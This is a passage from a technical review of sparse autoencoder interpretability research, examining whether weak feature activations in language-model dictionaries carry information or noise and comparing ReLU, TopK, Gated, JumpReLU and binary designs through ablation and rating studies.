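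This is the most direct evidence that a dictionary's weak activations help a language model's predictions. However, the post doesn't compare the result with a matched removal of random or strong activations, and it doesn't rescale the activations that remain, so some of the 0.08 may come from the reconstruction being shorter. The researchers also dropped the residual, which makes removing weak activations from an L1 SAE look more harmful. They don't give the loss with every feature removed, which would be needed to convert the 0.08 into a share of the dictionary's total effect. Because the threshold was global, it also removed activations that were strong for features with a low maximum.

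The model's loss was also unusually high, around 5.0 instead of 3.5. The researchers explained that this version of Pythia predicts poorly when a text sample starts in the middle of a document, as most of theirs did. After a reader questioned the high loss, they repeated most of the measurements on the text collection used to train the SAE. The loss was lower and the results were similar, except at low L0. They didn't update the comparison of the four cut-off rules, which came from a different SAE.

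A commenter on Aizi's post claimed, without giving figures, that removing small activations raises the loss less than removing large ones, but that the small ones still matter. The Pythia experiment supports the second claim. The first is plausible given the sizes involved, but testing it would require removing strong activations as well.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured how reconstruction error in trained SAEs changed with the number of activations kept on each token, starting with the strongest. In ReLU SAEs, the error kept falling until all positive activations were included, so even the weakest ones helped on average. In TopK SAEs, the error fell until slightly beyond the k used in training, then rose substantially as more activations that training had left out were added. These extra activations had a smaller effect on next-token loss, which shows that weak activations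 can affect reconstruction error and loss differently.

They also found that training a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and then removing its weak activations was sometimes more efficient than using a higher penalty to reach the same L0. This is probably because a higher penalty also shrinks strong activations, while a threshold leaves them intact. The finding suggests that removing weak activations is a reasonable way to increase sparsity, but it doesn't show that removing them is harmless.

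Balagansky and colleagues made similar cuts on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 65,536 features. Ordinary TopK SAEs performed poorly when limited to fewer active features than in training. As the researchers reduced k from 128, more features became almost dead, firing less than once in 100,000 tokens. Such a cut removes nearly all firings of some features instead of removing only each feature's weak activations. The researchers measured explained variance, not next-token loss, so the experiment does not show how much the removed activations matter downstream.

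Their results also show that the cutting rule can affect the outcome. A TopK SAE trained with 64 active features explained 85.77% of the variance with its usual rule and 85.11% with a fixed threshold that gave the same average number of active features. Researchers studying weak firings could mistake a difference of this size for a real effect if they used one rule for the baseline and another for the thresholded run.

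In a comment on Burget's May 2024 post, Joseph Bloom called for a thorough study of such removals. The call came out of a debate about how many features should be active on each token. Burget had cited a rule of thumb of 20 to 100, while Anthropic's SAEs had up to 300. Bloom considered that weak features might contribute little, that the true number might be very high, or that it might depend on details such as model size and context length.

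The later reconstruction experiments partly address this call. A fuller test would need to set cut-offs relative to each feature's maximum, measure loss and KL divergence with the residual treated consistently, include matched removals, and cover more than one model and SAE design. It should also report results for individual features, because the average effect could be small even if weak activations matter a great deal for a minority of features.

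### Clamping activations to two values

A more drastic test reduces an activation to just two values, one low and one high. Gao and colleagues tried this in weight-sparse transformers trained to predict Python code. The sparsest of these models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. The test used nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These nodes were parts of a specially trained model, not features of an SAE.

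The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of nodes that reached a task loss of 0.15, holding every deleted node at its average activation. They then inserted a step function at every remaining node:

- output ℓ if the activation is below (ℓ + r)/2
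- output r otherwise

To find starting values for ℓ and r, they tried thresholds at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the node's lowest to its highest observed activation. For each threshold, they set ℓ to the average of the activations below it and r to the average of those above it, and kept the option that hurt performance least. They introduced the step gradually by lowering a parameter t from 1, where the function leaves activations unchanged, to 0, where it is a pure step. The schedule was t = (1 − progress)⁵, so t had fallen to 0.03 by the halfway point.

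For the invented feature with firings at 0.5, 3 and 8, the candidate thresholds of 2, 4 and 6 all effectively delete the weak firings. Suppose the feature is off on 99,000 tokens and fires 900, 90 and 10 times at those activations. With a threshold of 2, r is 3.5 and ℓ is 0.0045, so the firings at 0.5 become almost zero and those at 3 and 8 become identical. With either of the higher thresholds, r is 8 and the firings at 3 almost disappear as well.

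Gao and colleagues report that binarisation often worked but the results were very noisy. They show the task loss after binarisation only in a chart, averaged over tasks. Pruning had already brought every task to the same loss, so differences in the chart reflect the binarisation. With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, models with more total parameters tended to tolerate binarisation better. With the total held fixed, models with more nonzero weights also tended to tolerate it better, even though sparser weights otherwise made the models easier to interpret.

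Some nodes clearly needed more than two values. One task requires the model to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. A node in its circuit takes three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a simple list and inside a nested list. A two-value version has to merge the middle value with one of the others. If it merges "inside a simple list" with "outside a list", it deletes a weaker activation that has a precise meaning.

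The model uses this gradation to track how deeply brackets are nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to one entry of the residual stream, where a larger value means deeper nesting. A later head applies a threshold to that value. In a long list the average becomes diluted, and the model wrongly predicts a single closing bracket for a nested list. The errors closely followed the size of the activation, which is good evidence that its strength affects the output. The activations of other nodes, especially in the keys that attention uses to find relevant tokens, grew continuously through the text, which let the model favour recent tokens.

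These examples prove that a transformer can use intermediate activations for computation, but they don't show how common this is among SAE features. The tasks are narrow, and the models contain far fewer competing signals than an ordinary language model. An SAE feature, unlike a node that counts brackets, may also activate weakly because the SAE has separated concepts imperfectly.

Binarisation flattens differences among strong activations as well as removing weak ones, so either change could be responsible if the task loss rises. For an SAE, a researcher could separate the effects by running the model once with weak activations set to zero and strong ones unchanged, and once with weak activations unchanged and every strong one set to the feature's average strong activation. Quirke and colleagues avoid post-hoc binarisation by training dictionaries with binary activations from the start,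 so the remaining features can compensate.

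## Training dictionaries that do not fire weakly

An SAE that learned to use weak activations may depend on them, so thresholding it after training can do damage that a differently trained SAE would avoid. Several newer designs limit weak activations during training. At the same L0, they reconstruct the model's vector better than the original ReLU design, and people find their features about as easy to interpret. But part of this gain comes from measuring strong activations more accurately, and training can move the information weak activations carried into other features. So a new dictionary can work well without weak activations even if they mattered in the old one.

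### How each design limits weak activations

Let z be a feature's pre-activation, the number that the encoder computes before it applies an activation function. The designs differ in how they turn z into the activation f:

| Design | Activation function |
|---|---|
| ReLU | f = max(0, z) |
| TopK | f = z if z is among the k largest on the token, otherwise 0 |
| Gated | f = max(0, z) if a separate gate g is above 0, otherwise 0 |
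| JumpReLU | f = z if z > θ, otherwise 0 |
| Binary TopK | f = 1 if z is positive and among the k largest, otherwise 0 |

A TopK SAE needs no L1 penalty, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trains it on squared error alone. TopK keeps the k strongest features on each token, so it sets no minimum activation for any feature. A feature that reaches 40 on other tokens can still fire at 1 on a token where fewer than k other features are stronger.

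In an L1 SAE, the same penalised number determines both whether a feature fires and how strongly. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separated the two in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The gate g determines whether the feature fires, z sets the strength, and the L1 penalty applies only to positive values of g. An extra loss term trains the gates to be useful for reconstruction.

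The gate and the strength share one encoder direction. If a is the dot product of the input with that direction, then g = a + b_g and z = ρa + b_z, where ρ is a learned positive scale. The gate opens when z exceeds

θ = b_z − ρb_g

With ρ = 1, b_z = −0.5 and b_g = −2, this threshold is 1.5, so the feature can't have an activation between 0 and 1.5.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) directly learned a separate θ for each feature. They replaced the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed λ for every active feature, however weakly it fires.

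The formula for removing a single firing gives the approximate value of the threshold θ after training. Raising θ slightly turns off the activations just above it. Each removal adds θ² + 2θ(e·d) to the squared error and lowers the penalty by λ, and training settles where these two changes cancel on average. If the residual e has no average component along d for these activations, the threshold is √λ.

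JumpReLU training removes activations that contribute too little to reconstruction. Its loss doesn't measure the model's output, so it can remove a weak activation even if that activation has a large downstream effect. Removal also depends on an activation's absolute size, so a feature with a high maximum can still fire at a small fraction of that maximum.

Thresholds leave all the variation above the cut-off in place. Gao and colleagues point out that a full account of a feature must explain why it fired as strongly as it did, or else claim that the strength is irrelevant. Binary designs avoid the problem by giving every firing the same strength. Quirke and colleagues set every positive activation that survives TopK to 1. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use a step function without a ranking, so f is 1 whenever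 z is at least 0. They control how often features fire with a penalty on

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p_i is the share of a training batch on which feature i is active. A second penalty discourages features from firing in correlated patterns.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage, the L1 penalty's pull towards zero, lowers strong and weak activations alike by λ/2 and removes any signal smaller than that. The invented example below has four features with perpendicular directions on one token, with λ = 1 for the ReLU SAE and a threshold of 1 for the JumpReLU SAE:

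| True strength | ReLU with L1 | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| **Active features** | 3 | 2 |
| **Squared error** | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The JumpReLU SAE has a lower error with fewer active features, even though it deletes a real signal of 0.7. Measuring the two stronger signals correctly reduces the error more than dropping the weak one increases it. A better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the missing weak activations were noise.

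Removing shrinkage would help even if weak activations carried no information. If 50 strong features with perpendicular directions are active and λ is 1, shrinkage adds 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 to the squared error. Restoring the features' true strengths eliminates this error without changing L0. Shrinkage also makes some signals look weaker than they are, such as the 1.2 that becomes 0.7 in the table.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a ratio that equals 1 when reconstructions have the right length on average and falls below 1 when they are too short. In a one-layer model, the ratio was below 1 for ReLU SAEs and fell further as the penalty increased, while it stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs. With typical settings, Gated SAEs needed half as many active features to reach a comparable reconstruction.

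To measure how much of this gain came from fixing shrinkage, they froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* similarly found that refitting the activations closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the rest to better encoder and decoder directions. Weak activations may also contribute, because the rescaled SAE still had all of them and each one adds as much to L0 as a strong activation. They suggest that pruning the many weak activations of ReLU SAEs might close some of the gap. If it did, weak activations would be an inefficient use of L0, but their combined effect could still be substantial.

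### Randomly chosen activations become easier to describe

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that TopK makes random examples of a feature's activity more monosemantic, meaning more consistently about one concept, "by effectively clamping small activations to zero". The evidence comes from Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. For features from GPT-2 small, the researchers built each description from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and used another 16 to measure recall, the share of activations that the description covers. TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs with the same number of features and a similar L0. Their precision, the share of the description's matches on which the feature fires, was slightly lower, at just over 0.9 times the ReLU figure.

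A random sample contains weak and strong activations in their natural proportions, so this is a good test of what a typical activation represents, but it does not measure how much that activation affects the model. The two SAEs match in size and L0, so they have about the same total number of activations. TopK has therefore redistributed the activations across features and tokens, and its features aren't simply the ReLU features without their weak range. The paper reports that many random activations are still not monosemantic enough, especially in GPT-4.

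Its loss measurements are more relevant to downstream effect. In GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs raised the next-token loss less than other designs with the same squared error. The parts of the vector that a TopK SAE misses therefore seem to matter less to the model, and weak signals could be among them. Shrinkage could also explain the difference from ReLU SAEs, whose error includes part of every strong feature, but it can't explain the difference from Gated SAEs, which have little shrinkage.

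Human raters find much smaller differences between the designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge 342 features without telling them which came from Gated SAEs and which from ReLU SAEs. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters looked mainly for an explanation of the strongest examples, so they could easily have missed a difference in the weak range.

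The ratings in *Jumping Ahead* covered the full range of activations. Five raters judged 405 features from JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, and found the three designs similarly interpretable. All three have a mechanism for removing small activations, and the study included no ordinary ReLU SAE for comparison, so it can't show whether that mechanism makes features more interpretable.

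### Anthropic's replication

In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared TopK and Gated SAEs with its standard L1 design. The team asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Both new designs gave a clearly better trade-off between L0 and squared error, although the team had spent less effort on optimising them. It also counted how many features fired often:

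| SAE | L0 | Features firing on over 1% of tokens | Features firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The standard and Gated SAEs have almost the same L0, but the Gated SAE has 14 times as many features that fire on more than one token in a thousand. The two dictionaries evidently spread their activations across features very differently. This makes it hard to match a feature in one with a feature in the other and attribute any difference to the loss of its weak activations.

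The team then rated 100 features without knowing which SAE each came from. They gave each feature a score from 1 to 5 for how consistent its examples were and another for how complex a concept it represented. They found no discernible difference between the designs. But they had hidden the lowest activation ranges, where Gated and TopK SAEs have noticeably different patterns that would have revealed the design to the raters. They also doubted that consistency at such low activations mattered much. The result is therefore evidence only that the new designs preserve the quality of middle and strong activations.

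Anthropic also automatically tested 200 to 250 features from each of four SAEs. A language model described each feature and predicted its activations from the description, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE scored as well as a standard SAE that had a lower L0 and a much larger reconstruction error. The team warned that the test might be easier for the Gated and TopK SAEs because they have many fewer weak activations, while their middle and upper activation ranges could be much the same as the standard SAE's.

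The size of this advantage depends on the score. Take the invented feature that fires 900 times at 0.5, 90 times at 3 and 10 times at 8 in a sample of 100,000 tokens. Suppose a description predicts the strong activations perfectly and predicts zero everywhere else. If the weak activations disappeared, its correlation with the real activations would rise from 0.93 to 1, and its recall would rise from 10% to 100%. The description and the strong activations would not change, so neither increase would reflect a better understanding of the feature.

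A possible drawback of the new designs was that some features fired very often. In a TopK SAE with k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of features that fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The most frequent features in a run with k = 20 were less concerning. *Jumping Ahead* reported that fewer than 0.06% of features fired on more than a tenth of tokens, or at most 78 in a dictionary of about 131,000. But 78 such features would still supply at least about 8 activations per token on average, a sizeable part of an L0 below 100.

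### Binary dictionaries

Quirke and colleagues tested binary activations on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. Most of their dictionaries were skip-transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE but predicts the output of one of the model's neuron layers from that layer's input, and a skip-transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output. The continuous and binary versions both used TopK, which already omits many small activations, so the comparison tests the effect of also removing all variation in strength among the activations that remain.

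A language model described each feature from 40 texts, drawn from every decile of its activations. It then classified 50 texts where the feature fired and 50 random texts where it didn't. In the detection test it judged whole texts, and in the fuzzing test it judged whether a highlighted token activated the feature. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the larger model, with k = 32, the average scores were:

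| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features weighted equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, all features weighted equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by firing frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

The binary version did better on all four, but these scores come from one training run per design. For the smaller model, the researchers trained three runs at each of several values of k. The binary version matched or beat the continuous one in every fuzzing comparison when features were weighted equally, but it often did worse when they were weighted by how often they fire. The paper concludes overall that continuous dictionaries have a slight advantage after the frequency adjustment, which fits the results for the smaller model but not the larger one.

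Binary dictionaries also had a higher reconstruction error and raised the model's loss more when substituted for the original layer. The researchers couldn't recommend them for most purposes. The designs were closer on a test of how well a few features can identify known concepts. After further training to match the model's output, the binary version was better at three of four layers, scoring 67.8 against 60.4 at layer 9.

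The frequency adjustment matters because the binary dictionaries had more features that fire very often. At layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, one binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. One such feature can change the average substantially. Suppose 99 features each have an F1 score of 0.9 and fire on 0.1% of tokens, and one more has a score of 0.5 and fires on half of them. The average score is 0.90 with equal weights but 0.57 when weighted by frequency.

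Quirke and colleagues suggest that training pushes the information from low activations into these very frequent features. This is reasonable, but they didn't trace any information from one to the other. The frequent features may instead compensate for the lost differences between strong activations.

Several binary features can together represent the strength of a signal. Cho and colleagues include an option that does this deliberately, combining several binary activations into one real number. For example, three features with the same direction and lengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 can represent any strength from 0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5. A dictionary can therefore remove weak activations from every feature and still encode weak signals through the combination of features that fire.

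The poorly interpretable features of a binary dictionary also affect the model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues found little link between interpretability score and ablation effect in a binary transcoder, where every firing has an activation of 1. Weak activation therefore can't explain why some of its features were hard to describe.

A high score can also hide a loss of sensitivity. One binary feature with perfect scores fires on "search" and related words, but not on several other instances of the same words. The test rarely detects such gaps because it uses randomly chosen non-activating texts. If a continuous feature would have fired weakly on those instances, making it binary could remove correct weak detections along with wrong ones and still raise its score.

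Cho and colleagues report a better result with a binary autoencoder, which avoided very frequent features and produced more interpretable features than the SAEs they compared it with. They scored interpretability with their own method, so their results aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores. The contrast still suggests that very frequent features depend partly on the training objective. Quirke and colleagues suspect that mixed meanings can't be eliminated from a model's activity, but the binary autoencoder weakens the case for this because it avoids very frequent features, the most visible sign of mixed meanings. However, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that rounding to binary values loses information, so some weak signals may have ended up in the reconstruction error.

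### When too few features can fire

Designs that remove weak activations can reach a given reconstruction error with a lower L0. Anthropic welcomed this in 2024 and suggested aiming for greater sparsity, partly because of the uninterpretable features at k = 100. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 too low makes the features worse.

One experiment used artificial data made from 50 known features with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every feature in the SAE mixed in parts of others, with a positive sign for features that tended to occur together and a negative sign for those that tended not to. Training for low error favoured these incorrect features because their mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features at the same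 L0.

For example, suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and B is present on a fifth of the tokens that contain A. Only one feature can fire on these tokens. If it points exactly along A, the squared error is 1 where B is also present and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.20. Tilting the feature 10 degrees towards B lowers the error to 0.66 where both are present and raises it to 0.03 where only A is present, which reduces the average to 0.16.

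The tilt can also produce weak activations. If the encoder has the same direction as the decoder, a token with B alone gives this feature a pre-activation of 0.17. A ReLU SAE with no offset would fire weakly on that token, which would be a clue that the feature is mixed. A threshold of 0.5 would remove this weak activation but leave the decoder direction tilted, so each strong activation for A would still add some of B to the reconstruction. This is an inference from the geometry, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't measure weak activations separately.

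Their toy experiments also suggest that a low L0 is hard to correct later. SAEs that started training with an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11 still ended with many wrong features, while those that started at 20 learned the correct ones.

The evidence from language models is less direct because their true features are unknown. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, SAEs identified known concepts best at an L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The researchers also found signs that the same L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. This is a reason to prefer thresholds that vary by feature, but it doesn't imply that the best threshold always removes the weak range.

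These results make it hard to interpret a retrained dictionary that performs well. Information from the old weak activations could now be in stronger activations of other features, in tilted directions or in the residual. Later layers still receive it through the reconstruction in the first two cases, and the SAE has discarded it only in the last.

A researcher could check whether the information in the weak activations moved elsewhere in the dictionary by running both SAEs on the same text. On each token, the old SAE's weak activations add up to a vector r. Two linear regressions could predict r, one from the new SAE's reconstruction and one from its residual, with both tested on held-out text. If the reconstruction predicts r well, training has probably moved much of the information elsewhere in the dictionary. If only the residual predicts r and the loss has not risen, the weak activations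 are more likely to have had no downstream effect. The researcher would first need to correct the old SAE's shrinkage, because more accurate strong activations in the new SAE could offset the damage from losing the weak ones.

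## Testing whether weak firing is noise or computation

Even if a retrained dictionary succeeds, that doesn't show what weak firings did in the old one, so researchers have to test the possible causes in the old dictionary. Weak firing is noise if the model predicts at least as well without it, and computation if later layers use it to predict better. One feature can have weak firings of both kinds.

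### Five explanations

Templeton and colleagues suggest five reasons why a feature might fit its description less well at low activation. They didn't test them against each other, but each one predicts something different about what happens when the weak firings are removed:

| Explanation | Expected result of removal | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation strength represents the model's confidence | Loss rises on ambiguous text | Resolve the ambiguity: the firing should become strong or stop |
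| The feature responds weakly to related concepts | Loss rises on related text | Use text that is clearly about the related concept: the firing should stay weak |
| Overlapping directions interfere | Reconstruction error falls, and loss stays level or falls | Subtract the interfering concept from x and encode again: the firing should stop |
| The SAE learned a direction slightly off the right one | Error rises, because the feature was supplying part of another concept | Train another SAE on the same model: the weak firings should change more than the strong ones |
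| The description is slightly wrong | Loss rises on text outside the description | Write a new description that covers the weak examples and score it on new text |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature illustrates how to tell whether a feature fires weakly because the model is unsure the concept is present or because the text is about a related concept. The words "the bridge in San Francisco" could refer to the Golden Gate Bridge or the Bay Bridge. If activation represents confidence, the feature should fire at medium strength on those words, and strongly if the text has already mentioned orange towers. A passage about Alcatraz isn't ambiguous in this way. If the feature fires weakly on it because the two landmarks are related, more detail about the prison shouldn't change the activation much.

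A wrong description is the easiest problem to fix, because fixing it requires no change to the model or the SAE. If the feature really represents landmarks around San Francisco Bay, a broader description would fit many more of its weak firings, and those firings would be computation rather than noise.

Interference and a misaligned direction are harder to tell apart, because both make a feature fire on an unrelated concept. Under interference, other features already reconstruct the concept, so the weak firing adds something unnecessary, whereas a misaligned feature may supply a part of the concept that no other feature supplies.

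### A worked case of interference

Suppose a token contains only concept A, at strength 8, so x = 8a, where a is a direction of length one. Feature B represents something else, but its encoder vector, also of length one, has a cosine of 0.1 with a. Its bias is −0.5. The pre-activation of B is

0.1 × 8 − 0.5 = 0.3

Feature B fires at 0.3 even though its own concept is absent. The bias blocks weaker interference from A, so A makes B fire only when A's strength exceeds 5.

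If A's feature already reconstructs x exactly, B's firing adds 0.3d to the reconstruction, for a squared error of 0.09. Setting B's activation to zero removes this error. But the same activation can also carry real content, as the table shows. The table is based on the assumptions that B's encoder and decoder point in the same direction and that A's feature always reconstructs its own part exactly.

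| Content of the token | Activation of B | Error with the firing | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 8 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| B at 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| A at 8 and B at 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Activation strength doesn't distinguish the first two rows, but subtracting A's contribution and encoding the remainder does. B's activation then drops to zero on the first token, while B still fires at 0.3 on the second. The test is less reliable for mixed cases. In the last row, subtracting A's contribution leaves B with a pre-activation of −0.2, so B doesn't fire even though half of its original activation was real.

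The result also depends on how far the activation of A's feature falls short. If an L1 penalty with λ = 1 shrinks it to 7.5, B's accidental firing makes up a little of the shortfall, and removing that firing lowers the error by 0.06 instead of 0.09. If the shortfall were more than 1.5, removing the accidental firing would raise the error.

A change in the model's output is weaker evidence here than a change in reconstruction error. An ablation that keeps the residual gives later layers x − 0.3d. On the first token, the model never added the 0.3d that the ablation subtracts, so the output could change slightly even though the firing was noise. Subtracting random vectors of the same length, as a control, would show whether the change is unusual.

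Interference may also be a problem for the model itself. Templeton and colleagues point out that overlapping directions could make it harder for Claude 3 Sonnet to activate its features on exactly the right examples. In the worked case, a later neuron that reads the direction d would receive an input of 0.8 from A. If its threshold is below 0.8, it will respond to a concept that isn't there. This would affect the output, but it would probably make the predictions worse.

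### Real effects that make predictions worse

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show that interference can harm predictions in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They studied virtual weights, the direct connections between tokens, features and outputs obtained by multiplying the model's matrices together. One example involves the token "IN", which comes before the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest direct weight to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

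They scored each weight for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence caused by removing the weight, based on the same ½ Var_p formula that applies to small activations. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

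Across the model, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness separated them better than size did. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, and those in between were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

These results apply to weak firings only by analogy, since a weight is fixed and an activation changes from token to token. But together the two scores still distinguish inert weak firings from harmful ones. Removing inert firings barely changes the output probabilities, while removing harmful ones changes them and lowers the loss.

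Classifying the middle range takes a lot of data because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of 1,111 weights. In another sample, they found that almost half the weights had positive average helpfulness, but they estimated that about 2.4% of all weights would be enough to preserve 90% of the total. Weak firings could similarly be useful on average and still make up a small share of a feature's effect.

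### What weak firings could encode together

Several weak firings may jointly encode something that no single feature's description mentions. A commenter on Aizi's post about Claude 3 Sonnet's features imagined a later feature that is a linear combination of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature. Someone who understands only the bridge feature's strong firings could explain the later feature when the bridge feature is strongly active, but not when a weak bridge firing combines with weak positive sentiment. The commenter also suggested that a model might represent deception by weakly activating other features together.

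Aizi, replying as Robert_AIZI, agreed that this kind of limitation worried him. He suggested displaying features as active only above about half their maximum activation. This would make a feature easier to interpret, but it would hide the activations needed to explain the commenter's example.

Ablating one feature at a time can give a badly wrong estimate of such a combination's effect. Suppose a later neuron adds the two activations and outputs any excess over 1.5. If both activations are 1, the neuron outputs 0.5. Removing either one lowers the output by 0.5, and so does removing both, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. If the neuron instead outputs the sum, capped at 1, removing either activation changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. A test therefore needs four runs: one with both features intact, one without the first, one without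 the second, and one without both.

Weak activations may also help locate a point on a curved structure. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, models represent some things as curved shapes, which a group of SAE features can capture together even though no single feature can. Researchers had initially hoped that each direction would be a single concept and its magnitude something like intensity or confidence. For example, if two features point at 0° and 90° on a circle, their activations at 10° are 0.98 and 0.17. A description of the second feature based on its strongest examples would fit this token badly, but deleting the 0.17 would move the represented point from 10° to 0°.

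There is little experimental evidence for joint encoding. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared prompts containing a noun with the same prompts after adding an adjective. Features that stopped firing when the adjective was added tended to have slightly lower interpretability scores than features that stayed active. The paper suggests that the features that stopped firing may take part in more distributed or context-dependent computation, and calls this weak supporting evidence. The evidence is only indirectly related to weak activations because the paper grouped features by whether they stayed active, not by how strongly they fired.

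A feature that looks like an artefact can still have a function. Researchers had long disagreed about whether very frequent features, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens, mean anything. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they do. Some of the features it describes track a token's position in the text, and others are linked to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's prediction is. A search for a shared topic in the text could easily miss these functions. However, these features fire often, which doesn't mean that they fire weakly.

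### Small activations that normalisation enlarges

A later layer can also make small activations large again. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a language model's neurons to make them easier to interpret. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a set of positive weights that add up to one and favour the largest inputs:

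SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

This turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A signal survives if it is concentrated in one neuron but shrinks if it is spread over many.

On its own, switching to SoLU reduced performance by as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation directly after SoLU restored the lost performance. Normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so it turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues concluded that normalisation may let the model keep using spread-out signals "in smaller activations". Such signals would have a large effect only when no neuron is strongly active on the same token.

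The researchers looked at texts from the full range of activations, before and after normalisation. One of them then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's low activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text. The sorting was informal and the person doing it knew which examples were which, so the researchers warn of possible bias, although the effect seemed too striking to be an illusion.

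This supports the idea that normalisation enlarges unrelated signals, but nobody removed the small activations to measure what the model lost. The drop in performance without normalisation is closer to a causal test. However, the researchers originally added normalisation to improve training and control the scale of activations, and they attribute only part of its benefit to recovered signals.

The units were also neurons in a specially designed model. The account could also be tested on SAE features by grouping weak firings according to how strongly other features are active on the same token. If normalisation makes weak signals important, removing a weak firing should have the largest effect where little else is active.

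### The Arabic feature in a second model

Templeton and colleagues expect that very weak activations aren't especially meaningful, but they support this only with a remark about reconstruction error. A comparison of two one-layer models gives more direct evidence that weak firing is noise.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second model, B, on the same data as model A but from a different random starting point, and trained an SAE on B. They searched for the B feature whose activations best matched those of A's Arabic feature over about 41 million tokens. The best match, B/1/1334, had a correlation of 0.91. It also responds to Arabic script, but is more specific than A's feature where its activation is between 0 and 1.

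B's Arabic feature is more specific than A's, so some of A's weak firing on other text is probably an accident of that model or its dictionary, not something every model trained on this data needs. The experiment can't show which, because the model and the dictionary both changed at once. Model B might also use a different feature to do what the weak firing does in A.

The high correlation doesn't show that the weak firings match. In 100,000 tokens, the invented feature fires 900 times at 0.5, 90 times at 3 and 10 times at 8. If another feature had the same strong firings but its weak ones all fell on different tokens, the correlation would still be 0.87.

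A better experiment would train two SAEs on each model. Weak firings that differ between SAEs of the same model probably come from the dictionary. Those that recur in both SAEs of a model but differ between models probably come from the model. These would still need an ablation test, because a quirk of one model can affect its predictions.

The training method can distort this comparison in either direction. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the vectors before training SAEs on them, then added that direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A feature may therefore fail to recur because of how the SAE was trained.

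Recurrence across SAEs doesn't prove computation either. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to fire where it should because a more specific one such as "algebra" has taken over part of its role. They trace this to the way SAEs are optimised, so the same error could appear in every SAE trained the same way.

### Running a model on descriptions

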